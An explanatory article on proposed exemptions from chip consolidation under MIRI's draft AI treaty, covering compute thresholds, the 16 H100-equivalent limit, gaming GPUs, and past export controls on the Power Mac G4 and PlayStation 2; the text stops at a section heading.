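# Exempting consumer GPUs, small clusters and scientific supercomputers from chip surrender

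## What chip consolidation would collect and what it might spare

Chip consolidation, also called chip surrender, is a proposed legal duty to place AI chips in declared facilities under monitoring. It appears in plans for an international halt or slowdown of AI development but has not been put into practice. The fullest text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with fifteen articles and a commentary by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, which also depends on both governments knowing where the chips are.

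A duty to surrender chips needs limits, because a gaming PC, a rack of servers in a university department and a national weather computer can all do the arithmetic that trains an AI model, though in very different amounts. Exemptions, which leave classes of hardware outside the duty, determine how many people it would affect and how much it would achieve.

### Why gather the chips at all

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its task. Training the most powerful models occupies thousands of specialised chips at once. It also takes data and algorithms, but people can copy those almost for free, whereas chips are physical objects. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, concludes that inspectors can therefore detect and measure large stocks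 of computing hardware, and governments can withhold it.

The hardware also comes from very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML builds. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty prefers controls on hardware to controls on software for this reason. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) relies on the same narrow supply chain for a separate proposal to put hard caps on AI computation.

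The reason to move the chips is that the same chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work. The draft treaty would restrict the training of new models but allow inference, which is the running of existing ones. To tell the two apart, inspectors would use cameras, readings of power draw and network traffic, and repeat runs of work that the operator had declared. Scher and colleagues point out that, with current technology, inspectors can do little of this without first knowing where the chips are. Chips that reported their own location or workload would help, but such methods are at an early stage, and owners could decline the firmware update.

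Proponents concede that this part of the argument is temporary. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate of two to five years for developing on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state working in secret. Once technicians had replaced the old chips with secure ones or retrofitted them, gathering the hardware might no longer be necessary. Until then, gathering it compensates for security features that today's chips lack. It would also speed up the response to a breach, since chips in a few known buildings are easier to watch and disable.

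Voluntary registration would be gentler, but the MIRI researchers reject it because some owners would refuse and because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. They also reject tracking only new chips, because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if those chips become a small share of the world's stock.

The draft treaty does not require confiscation, although "surrender" suggests it. A large data centre could stay in place and in private hands once inspectors had access. A laboratory with a few dozen data-centre chips might have to move them into someone else's building and use them over the network, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who gave up custody. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,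 2024), an earlier MIRI report, suggested tax incentives for universities and small start-ups that house their chips in large data centres. Owners who kept title would still have limited control, because the draft treaty would oblige operators to switch off their chips if inspectors could not satisfy themselves about how the chips were used.

### The units

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, which suits both games and neural networks. Nvidia's H100 is a GPU for data centres, and MIRI estimates that it has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. The H100 is no longer the newest model, but it is still used as a standard of comparison.

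FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ (3 trillion trillion). FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip can do each second, which for the H100 is about 989 trillion at 16-bit precision. Analysts use that speed to define the H100-equivalent, a unit for adding up different kinds of chips. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI hardware, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

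A training threshold is a limit, in FLOP, above which a training run needs monitoring or is illegal. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, has a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it places extra requirements on model providers but does not ban the models (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

A single H100 at its full rated speed would need about 32 years to reach the training threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs achieve perhaps half the rated speed, so a thousand H100s would need a little over three weeks. A limit on training can therefore be turned into a limit on hardware by keeping the number of unmonitored chips in any one place so small that a forbidden run there would take too long to be worth attempting.

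The conversion is only approximate, despite the decimals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, compares chips by their top 8-bit speed, while the draft treaty normally uses 16-bit speed, and the ratio between the two differs from chip to chip. Memory, bandwidth and software also affect how chips compare. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training, which helps here because the thresholds restrict training.

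### Who owns what

No one proposes exempting most AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent. Google alone holds about 5 million H100-equivalents. The developers of leading models often rent their computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them rented.

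The arguments about exemptions concern three borderline cases. Consumer GPUs, the graphics cards sold for gaming and home computers, belong mostly to individuals. Small research clusters belong to universities and young companies; according to MIRI, a well-funded university laboratory has about 16 H100s. Scientific supercomputers are large, publicly funded machines that run simulations for weather forecasting and physics, and some also do military work that their governments would not want foreign inspectors to see.

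Exempting all this hardware just because it is a small fraction of the total would be a mistake. One per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000. If a single actor could run that many together at half their rated speed, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, in about 16 days. Much of the case for exempting small hardware therefore depends on whether anyone could run it together.

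### Three ways to write an exemption

An exemption can depend on the use a chip is sold for, how much computing capacity is in one place, or the machine's purpose, and each criterion is prone to different errors.

American export controls come close to an exemption by product type. As Scher and Thiergart describe them, the rules identify advanced chips by total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. A buyer or customs officer can check these criteria on a specification sheet, without inspecting anyone's premises. But the sales category reflects how the manufacturer expected customers to use the chip, and they may use it differently. A warehouse full of gaming cards could be exempt while a single data-centre card in a student's desktop had to be surrendered. Chip designs also change, and American officials have already had to revise their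 criteria. Scher and colleagues decline to rely on a definition of "AI chip" because they see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips.

The draft treaty bases its exemption on total computing power and draws the line at 16 H100-equivalents, whether they come from gaming cards or server chips. Owners could evade this limit by splitting up their chips. Someone with 160 H100s could put 16 in each of ten rented rooms and declare nothing. At a larger scale, Scher and Thiergart imagine twenty data centres with 5,000 H100s each doing the work of one with 100,000. They suppose for illustration that the split adds 30 per cent to the cost, which a government bent on cheating could easily afford. The draft treaty forbids owners to break up clusters to escape it. That helps with law-abiding owners, but to catch the others, inspectors would still have to discover that the ten rooms had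 the same owner or were part of the same training run.

Exempting scientific computers by their purpose or type of owner could spare too many machines or too few, though it seems the most natural approach because few people think of a weather service as an AI developer. A general-purpose computer can change purpose with the next job in its queue, so one that forecasts storms by day could train a language model overnight. Meanwhile, a private firm running the same simulations could lose custody of its hardware because it has the wrong kind of owner.

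The draft treaty relaxes its limits on training for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but the chips used for them must still be housed in a monitored facility. Checking what a machine is doing requires inspection, so an exemption that also removed the inspectors would rely on trusting the owner.

### Two kinds of error

Any exemption rule can spare hardware that could train a dangerous model or burden people who pose no such risk. Lowering a size limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, for example, would make it harder to evade the rule by splitting up a large cluster, but it would also bring more laboratories under inspection. A better definition can sometimes reduce both errors, but no one has found one that eliminates them.

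Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring does harm, especially to privacy if it reaches consumer hardware, but still expect the danger from AI to outweigh those harms in most cases. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends Plan A, separates the direct burden of a rule from the burden of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine denies people cocaine, and enforcing it has also led to no-knock raids. For chips, the post guesses at a price rise of a few per cent and expects little harm from enforcement, since the government would inspect chip factories and data centres much as it inspects makers of controlled medicines. The comparison is fair for an industry of a few large firms, but it would weaken as the rules reached smaller owners and then households, which have no compliance departments and where inspectors would be visiting people's homes.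 Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

The risk on the other side is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model requires. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter that regulators should update and combine with other measures. Recent evidence has lowered the estimates. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold at that level would miss capable models. The company now favours 10²⁵.

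In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) read the disclosure as very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about 40 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a single university cluster remains far from the frontier. A mid-sized data centre is not far from it, since 5,000 H100s would reach the same total in about 47 days.

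The figures will also change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needs 5,000 chips today would need about 560 in two years, and a size limit that was safe when signed would exempt increasingly dangerous hardware. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. This is the main reason the draft treaty restricts research into more efficient training as well as the chips themselves. Without that restriction, the authorities would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered the computers in people's homes.

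## The draft agreement that draws the line at 16 H100-equivalents

MIRI's draft treaty would require any "covered chip cluster" to go into a monitored facility, so the definition of that term would determine whether a laboratory keeps custody of its chips. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025 and tightened the definition in April 2026.

### What counts as a covered cluster

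Scher and colleagues define a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more than 16 H100-equivalents of either computing capacity or memory. Sixteen H100s can together perform 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second and have 1,280 GB of memory (80 GB each).

The drafters also give the capacity limit in total processing performance (TPP), a measure that American export rules use too. It allows for chips that work at different precisions:

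TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each input. The 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate is a multiplication and an addition. For an H100 at 16-bit precision, the score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but b is half as large, so the score stays about the same. A cluster's score is the sum of its chips' scores, with no discount for slow connections between them. The limit is 16 × 15,824 = 253,184.

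Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to work on a shared job, however slow the links. The drafters picked 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people should not exceed it by accident. But the limit applies to the combined bandwidth between machines, so thirty PCs with 1 Gbit/s connections might exceed it together.

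"In the same place" has a similar problem. One of the drafters' examples is three eight-chip H100 servers "residing in the same building", and the definition does not mention ownership. Read literally, it could cover an apartment block where forty households each own a powerful gaming PC. The drafters plainly do not want that, since they chose the limit to keep regular people from breaking the rules, but a final text would have to exclude it. Their other examples are a GB200 NVL72 (a single Nvidia cabinet with 72 AI chips), Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer.

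MIRI added the memory limit in an April 2026 amendment because people can link small clusters together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which gives this reason, describes the limit as one on high-bandwidth memory, the expensive stacked kind found in data-centre AI chips. The amended definition uses the broader phrase "accelerator memory". Gaming cards use another kind of memory, so they would add nothing to the total under the narrower phrase but a good deal under the broader one.

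### What owners could and could not do

Governments would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every covered cluster, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, which would stop owners from reporting working chips as broken and then selling them. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move.

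Owners below the limit would not have to register or relocate anything. Article V, which contains the consolidation duty, would still bar them from pooling or networking their chips into a covered cluster, rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring, or using them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so they can notice when someone is assembling a larger cluster. The drafters considered requiring registration of every such chip but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once authorities have catalogued the clusters. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, since even the lower figure would fill 6,250 exempt clusters.

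The exemption would let owners keep their hardware, but the limits on training would still apply to anyone using it. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government responsible would have to report the run in advance, supply the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the facility. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of models that existed when the treaty took effect, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP, because many of those models are freely available and nobody could recall them. Running them unchanged would remain legal.

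An owner of 16 H100s could therefore be exempt from monitoring but still need two foreign inspectors to visit before a medium-sized training run.

### Why sixteen

The number comes mainly from arithmetic. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips achieve half of that in practice, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Sixteen of them then manage

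16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

and the times to the two main thresholds are

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years.

At 16-bit precision, both times would double. An operator could not stay under a threshold by using 8-bit precision, because the draft treaty would count every 8-bit operation in full.

A hobbyist is unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, since doing so takes a week of continuous work on half a million dollars' worth of chips. Crossing the upper threshold would require keeping the same run going for two years. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI observes that such a run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it. Money would be less of an obstacle, since MIRI estimates that a run at the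 upper threshold would cost around a million dollars.

The two-year figure applies to a model trained from scratch. For a model that someone has already downloaded, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP, which sixteen H100s would reach in 73 days. An evader could sustain a run of that length much more easily than a two-year run. The drafters do not discuss this case when they justify the number 16, and it is where the hardware limit fits the training limits least well.

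Scher and colleagues also cite cost as a reason for the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so very few individuals own that many, and nobody would reach the limit by owning a few old games consoles. They also think the training that 16 H100s can do in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, though this judgement depends on the treaty's ban on research into better algorithms.

The drafters did not set the limit lower partly because they doubt that anyone could enforce a lower one. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Satellites can identify the largest data centres by their size, electrical substations and waste heat, but not a rack or two in an office. For clusters near the limit, the drafters would rely mostly on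 compulsory declarations, offers to buy chips, sting operations and surveillance of the black market. They rate sales records, inspections and whistleblowers as only somewhat useful to a government looking for such clusters in its own country.

An appendix to the draft sets out how quickly the authorities might register clusters of each size. The dates follow the arithmetic closely:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned registration |
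|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

At nearly every cluster size in the table, inspectors would arrive shortly before a run that began on the first day could reach the banned threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The schedule works less well for sizes between those listed. The authorities would look for clusters of 100 or more H100s by day 100 but might take until the second year to find smaller ones. A concealed cluster of 90 H100s could reach the threshold in 130 days, so it could complete a prohibited run, and then several more, before the authorities were due to find it.

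The appendix also conflicts with the treaty's deadline. Article V gives governments 120 days to consolidate all covered clusters, including those just above the limit, but the drafters expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents to take up to two years. Many governments would be in breach for most of that time even if they acted in good faith. MIRI concedes in its post on the thresholds that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

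### The line applied to actual machines

How many H100s another chip counts as depends on which performance rating one uses. NVIDIA rates its GeForce RTX 5090, the top gaming card of the generation it launched in 2025, at 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second when the chip keeps its running totals in 16 bits. The rating is 209.5 trillion when it keeps them in 32 bits, which is more accurate and more usual in training. The H100's rating of 989 trillion is for 32-bit totals.

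The TPP formula does not distinguish between the two ratings. At the higher one, an RTX 5090 scores 419 × 16 = 6,704, or 0.42 of an H100, so 38 cards exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. On the stricter like-for-like comparison, each card counts as 0.21 of an H100, so it takes 76 cards to exceed the limit. Each card has 32 GB of memory, so 40 cards exactly reach the 1,280 GB memory limit and a 41st exceeds it. The table below uses the higher rating and counts gaming cards' memory.

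| Hardware in one building | H100-equivalents by operations | Memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with one RTX 5090 | 0.4 | 32 GB | No |
| 37 RTX 5090s | 15.7 | 1,184 GB | No |
| 38 RTX 5090s | 16.1 | 1,216 GB | Yes, by operations |
| 54 RTX 3090s (2020 model) | 7.8 | 1,296 GB | Yes, by memory |
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 16 | 1,280 GB | No, but exactly at both limits |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 24 | 1,920 GB | Yes |
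| One eight-chip B200 server | about 18 | about 1,440 GB | Yes, by both |
| Three desktops with 512 GB of shared memory each | under 1 | 1,536 GB | Only if shared memory counts |

A household with four or five gaming PCs is nowhere near the limit. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s would draw nearly 22 kilowatts at their rated power, without counting the computers that house them, so nobody would assemble that many by accident. But at the launch price of $1,999 each, they would have cost about $76,000, roughly a seventh of the drafters' $500,000 figure for 16 H100s, although buyers have often had to pay more. A small animation studio or a gaming café could own that many. The drafters' claim that the limit hardly affects individuals still holds, but by a smaller margin than the price of H100s suggests.

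The memory amendment has its largest effect on old cards. An RTX 3090 has 24 GB of memory, three-quarters as much as an RTX 5090, but is only about a third as fast. An owner could have kept 111 of them under the operations limit alone, but the memory limit cuts that to 53. The amendment also affects laboratories that bought the H200, a version of the H100 with the same processing speed and 141 GB of memory. The memory limit allows at most nine H200s.

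Two standard H100 servers, the most common way of owning 16 H100s, fall exactly on the line. The definition covers clusters with *more* than 16 H100-equivalents, so their owner would be exempt. Article V, though, describes exempt holdings as those with *less* than 16, which leaves exactly 16 in neither group. The definition would presumably prevail, but the owner could still become covered by adding one more AI card to a workstation down the corridor.

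The B200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, presents the opposite difficulty. One eight-chip server, the smallest unit in which many customers buy these chips, exceeds both limits. A laboratory that replaced two old servers with one new one would go from exempt to covered. Because the limit is based on computing power, it will correspond to fewer chips with each new generation. That is the right choice if the purpose is to restrict training, but it means that 16 H100-equivalents will soon stop matching the hardware of a well-funded university group.

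The last row shows the oddest case, desktop computers whose main processor and graphics unit share one pool of memory. Apple has sold its Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of shared memory, so three of them can hold more memory than 16 H100s, though their combined speed is well below that of one H100. If shared memory counts as "accelerator memory", three desktops in a design office would fall under international monitoring, even though a forbidden training run on them would take centuries. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI developers, has 128 GB of shared memory, so ten would sit exactly at the limit. The draft treaty does not specify whether such memory counts. An annex could count only memory that the manufacturer attaches directly to an AI chip, or could apply the memory limit only to clusters that also reach a minimum speed.

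### What is an AI chip?

Whether gaming cards belong in the table depends on the meaning of "AI chip". Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", but they list GPUs among the examples and add that the term may include hardware that was not designed for AI but that people can effectively repurpose. A gaming card fits these later parts of the definition, though not the opening words. In their commentary, they favour the broad reading, under which the treaty would require monitoring if an owner could configure the chips to train or run AI models and the total is above the limit.

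Defining AI chips by what they were designed for would exempt a warehouse full of gaming cards. Counting any chip that people can repurpose for AI would close that gap, but the treaty's definition would then also cover graphics cards in home computers.

Whether a gaming card counts as an AI chip could matter more to gamers than the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, since a single card is far below that limit. Article VI, which covers chip production, has the authorities track every new AI chip from the factory until its installation in a declared cluster. Read literally, if an RTX 5090 is an AI chip, people could keep the cards they have but no shop could sell them another. If it is only an "advanced" chip, the treaty's category for everything made with reasonably modern methods, shops in member countries could sell it freely. The sales ban may be unintended, because the same article presumes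 approval for sales of AI chips within member countries as long as the technical body tracks them. Even then, someone would keep a record of graphics-card sales.

The drafters decline to separate AI chips from other chips when defining clusters, but they expect inspectors at the factory to recognise AI chips easily by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The RTX 5090 has 680 of these circuits, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, but no high-bandwidth memory, so it meets only one of the two tests. An annex could make memory the deciding test, which would keep today's gaming cards on general sale while still counting them when somebody puts 38 in a room. The annex would need revising if a manufacturer changed the type of memory in its next card.

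*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more reassuringly that the most advanced AI chips are so specialised that tracking them would have few spillover effects. To support this, the site had compared the H100 with consumer CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, which are far slower at AI work. A reader objected online that gaming GPUs were the proper comparison, since their owners would reach the limit first. One of the drafters largely agreed, and thought the gap between an H100 and the best consumer GPUs was probably less than tenfold. Nvidia's ratings support that estimate, with an H100 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090 by TPP and 4.7 times on the like-for-like comparison.

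The same drafter expected the technical body to control some powerful desktop cards, which Nvidia markets for AI, as AI chips. The drafter thought having to ban the very best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", but banning consumer laptops would be very costly or impossible. The drafter held these opinions weakly and preferred to leave the definition to the technical body. That is reasonable for an illustrative text, but a government would want to know the definition before signing, because it determines whether the treaty affects a few thousand organisations or everyone who buys a graphics card.

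### Eight chips, or fifty thousand

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, suggests a lower limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. The book's website defends this limit in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. It argues that too high a limit would kill everyone, on the book's view of the danger, while too low a limit would hamper a few people who have interesting projects and can afford nine H100s, which cost at least $270,000. It concludes that nobody should try to find out exactly how large a data centre can safely be.

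That reasoning supports a low limit but not eight in particular, since it applies equally to four or one. The reason to stop lowering the limit is the burden of enforcement, which the argument leaves out and which grows quickly as the limit approaches hardware that ordinary people own. Eight H100s are at least a practical choice, because they make up one standard server. They would take four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

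A footnote in *Article II* of an earlier version of the draft treaty, on the same website, describes 16 as twice the book's "clearly-safe limit" but likely still safe for some time. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible future limit. The head of the technical body could lower the limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. The owner of a dozen H100s therefore could not count on staying exempt.

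The nearest thing to an official American limit was a reporting threshold thousands of times higher than 16 H100s. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the government. Until officials wrote a more detailed definition, the duty applied to machines in a single data centre with connections of over 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

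At 8-bit precision, the order's hardware limit was about 3,200 times MIRI's. A factor of 100 comes from the size of the training runs, since companies had to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP under the order, a hundred times MIRI's upper threshold. The other factor of about 32 comes from training time. Running at half speed, a cluster at the order's limit would reach the order's threshold in 23 days, while a cluster at MIRI's limit would take two years to reach MIRI's lower one. American officials wanted to know who could train a frontier model within a month and left the owners free to do it, whereas MIRI wants to make sure that nobody outside a monitored building can train even a model well behind the frontier.

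### Sixteen or sixty-four

One reader of the draft argued online that 16 is too low. The largest known training runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 16 H100s running at half their 16-bit speed would need almost 2,000 years to match one. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader proposed letting unmonitored clusters grow until they would need about 50 years to equal the frontier. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, this gave a limit of 64 H100s:

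(5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10) ÷ (64 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 1.6 billion seconds, or about 50 years.

One author replied that the difference between 5 × 10²⁶ and the treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ explained most of the disagreement. The author also recommended doing the calculation at 8-bit precision, which doubles each chip's speed and so cuts the 50 years to 25. To get back to 50 years, the reader would have to lower the limit to about 32 chips, so even on the reader's own assumptions the dispute is closer to a choice between 16 chips and 32.

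The reader and MIRI disagree about the threshold, though both accept that the frontier models of the time were not dangerous in the sense that matters here. The reader took this as a reason to let exempt hardware approach that level slowly. MIRI argues that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, that current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, and that the same computation would produce a more capable model by the time a treaty took effect. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, the tenfold allowance for better algorithms would last only about two years unless the research ban worked.

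If 10²⁴ FLOP is the right threshold, a limit of 64 H100s is hard to defend, because that many would reach it in six months, an ordinary length for a serious project. The reader's standard of 50 years is incompatible with MIRI's threshold, since even a single H100 would reach it in 32 years. No workable exemption can keep small hardware below 10²⁴ FLOP for decades, so the drafters settle for making the attempt slow and tedious.

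The difficulty of enforcement is a better argument for a higher limit than the one the reader made. If authorities might need two years to find hidden clusters of fewer than 100 chips, raising the limit to 64 would lose few reliable detections, and honest owners of 20 or 50 chips would not have to move them. But the authorities would lose the declarations those owners would have made. They would also lose the power to act on a hidden cluster of 40 chips simply because it exists, and would first have to prove that its owner was using it for a forbidden run.

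## Gaming hardware under export controls

The draft treaty leaves open whether a gaming card is an AI chip. Since October 2023, American export law has classified gaming cards largely by how the manufacturer sells them. This is the closest thing to a trial of a consumer exemption, although export controls are meant to keep particular countries behind and do not restrict what people in the United States may own. Before October 2023, governments had tried restricting any product above a performance limit, including products in ordinary shops.

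### A desktop computer over the limit

In the 1990s the United States rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1992 the Commerce Department decided that any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). By 1996 it had raised the limits and sorted countries into four tiers. Civilian customers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military customers there could buy machines of up to 2,000 MTOPS.

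The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) took effect on 3 August 1999 and immediately raised the third tier's civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS, but the military limit would not rise to 6,500 until 23 January 2000. Until then, exporters also still had to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, even to a civilian. Congress had required the delay so that it could review such changes.

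Apple released the Power Mac G4 four weeks later. TechJunkie's *Was Apple’s 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* gives the 450 MHz model a rating of 2,775 MTOPS, compared with about 1,300 for a desktop with Intel's Pentium III. A civilian in Beijing could have bought a G4 without an individual licence, but Apple would have had to name the customer in advance and give four government departments ten days to object. Dan Hoydysh, who spoke for computer makers at a U.S. Senate hearing in May 2000, said that an official also had to visit each machine after delivery. Manufacturers could not sell through distributors, because they had to know the final customer at the time of shipment. These conditions were workable for a company selling a few supercomputers a year but made little sense for a desktop.

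Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that the G4 was missing from Apple's product launch in Hong Kong that October, and that an Apple executive did not expect clearance before late January. But the official rule put Hong Kong in the second tier, where the limit was 20,000 MTOPS, so the law does not seem to have required Apple to leave the G4 out. Apple may have worried that machines would be taken on to the mainland. The company also ran a television advertisement that showed a G4 surrounded by American tanks, and its marketing claimed that the government had classified the computer as a weapon, which TechJunkie found to be untrue.

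The government responded by repeatedly raising the limit. The Bureau of Export Administration had already concluded that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were "uncontrollable" because they were widely available. The third-tier limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, almost a thousand times the figure ten years earlier. Officials still struggled to keep up. Hoydysh said that reviews took so long that industry had to predict the fastest mass-market computers nine months to a year ahead, and that the last forecast had missed the early arrival of the Macintosh.

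According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, the White House wanted a system that accounted for the "practical impossibility" of controlling chips that sell in the hundreds of thousands each month, but the Defense Department refused to let the limits rise automatically. Its objection had merit, because a computer can still have military uses when it is widely sold. Researchers had identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the President's report justifying that limit covered only 22 of them.

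Each new generation of gaming cards would be a reason to raise the performance limit in an AI treaty, as faster desktop computers were for export limits in 1999. But improvements in training methods would be a reason to lower it.

### Two PlayStations in a suitcase

Japan had a similar experience with Sony's PlayStation 2, which went on sale there in March 2000. Sony rated the console's processor at 6.2 billion operations a second, according to the technology site Make Tech Easier. Japanese officials thought the console's components might be useful in missile guidance because they could process high-quality images quickly. The encryption on its memory card was a separate concern.

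The Japanese rule exempted low-value shipments. Chang (2000) reported for Reuters in *Sony* that exporters needed the trade ministry's approval for controlled goods worth more than 50,000 yen. A PlayStation 2 cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take one abroad freely but needed a permit for two. The penalty for exporting without a required permit was up to five years in prison or a fine of about $18,900, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*.

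The ministry relented within days of the press reports. Officials reclassified the console as a general-purpose product and simplified the procedure (Hong 2000, *Loosened Controls*). Sony had hardly suffered, since it already had permission to ship to the United States and Europe and regarded the controls as a little extra paperwork. A manufacturer could get a single approval for millions of consoles, but applying the same rule to individuals would have required a form from anyone taking two consoles to relatives overseas. That is a good reason to place any duty on chip makers and distributors before owners.

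A UPI story that circulated on the Information Security News mailing list discussed fears that Iraq might use PlayStations for military computing. United Nations sanctions banned computer hardware, but video games counted as toys, which inspectors did not look at closely. An Iraqi buyer would therefore have found it easier to import a processor inside a games console than inside a computer. The story also quoted a defence consultant who doubted that consoles would do much for Iraq's offensive capabilities.

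### Linking the machines that nobody controlled

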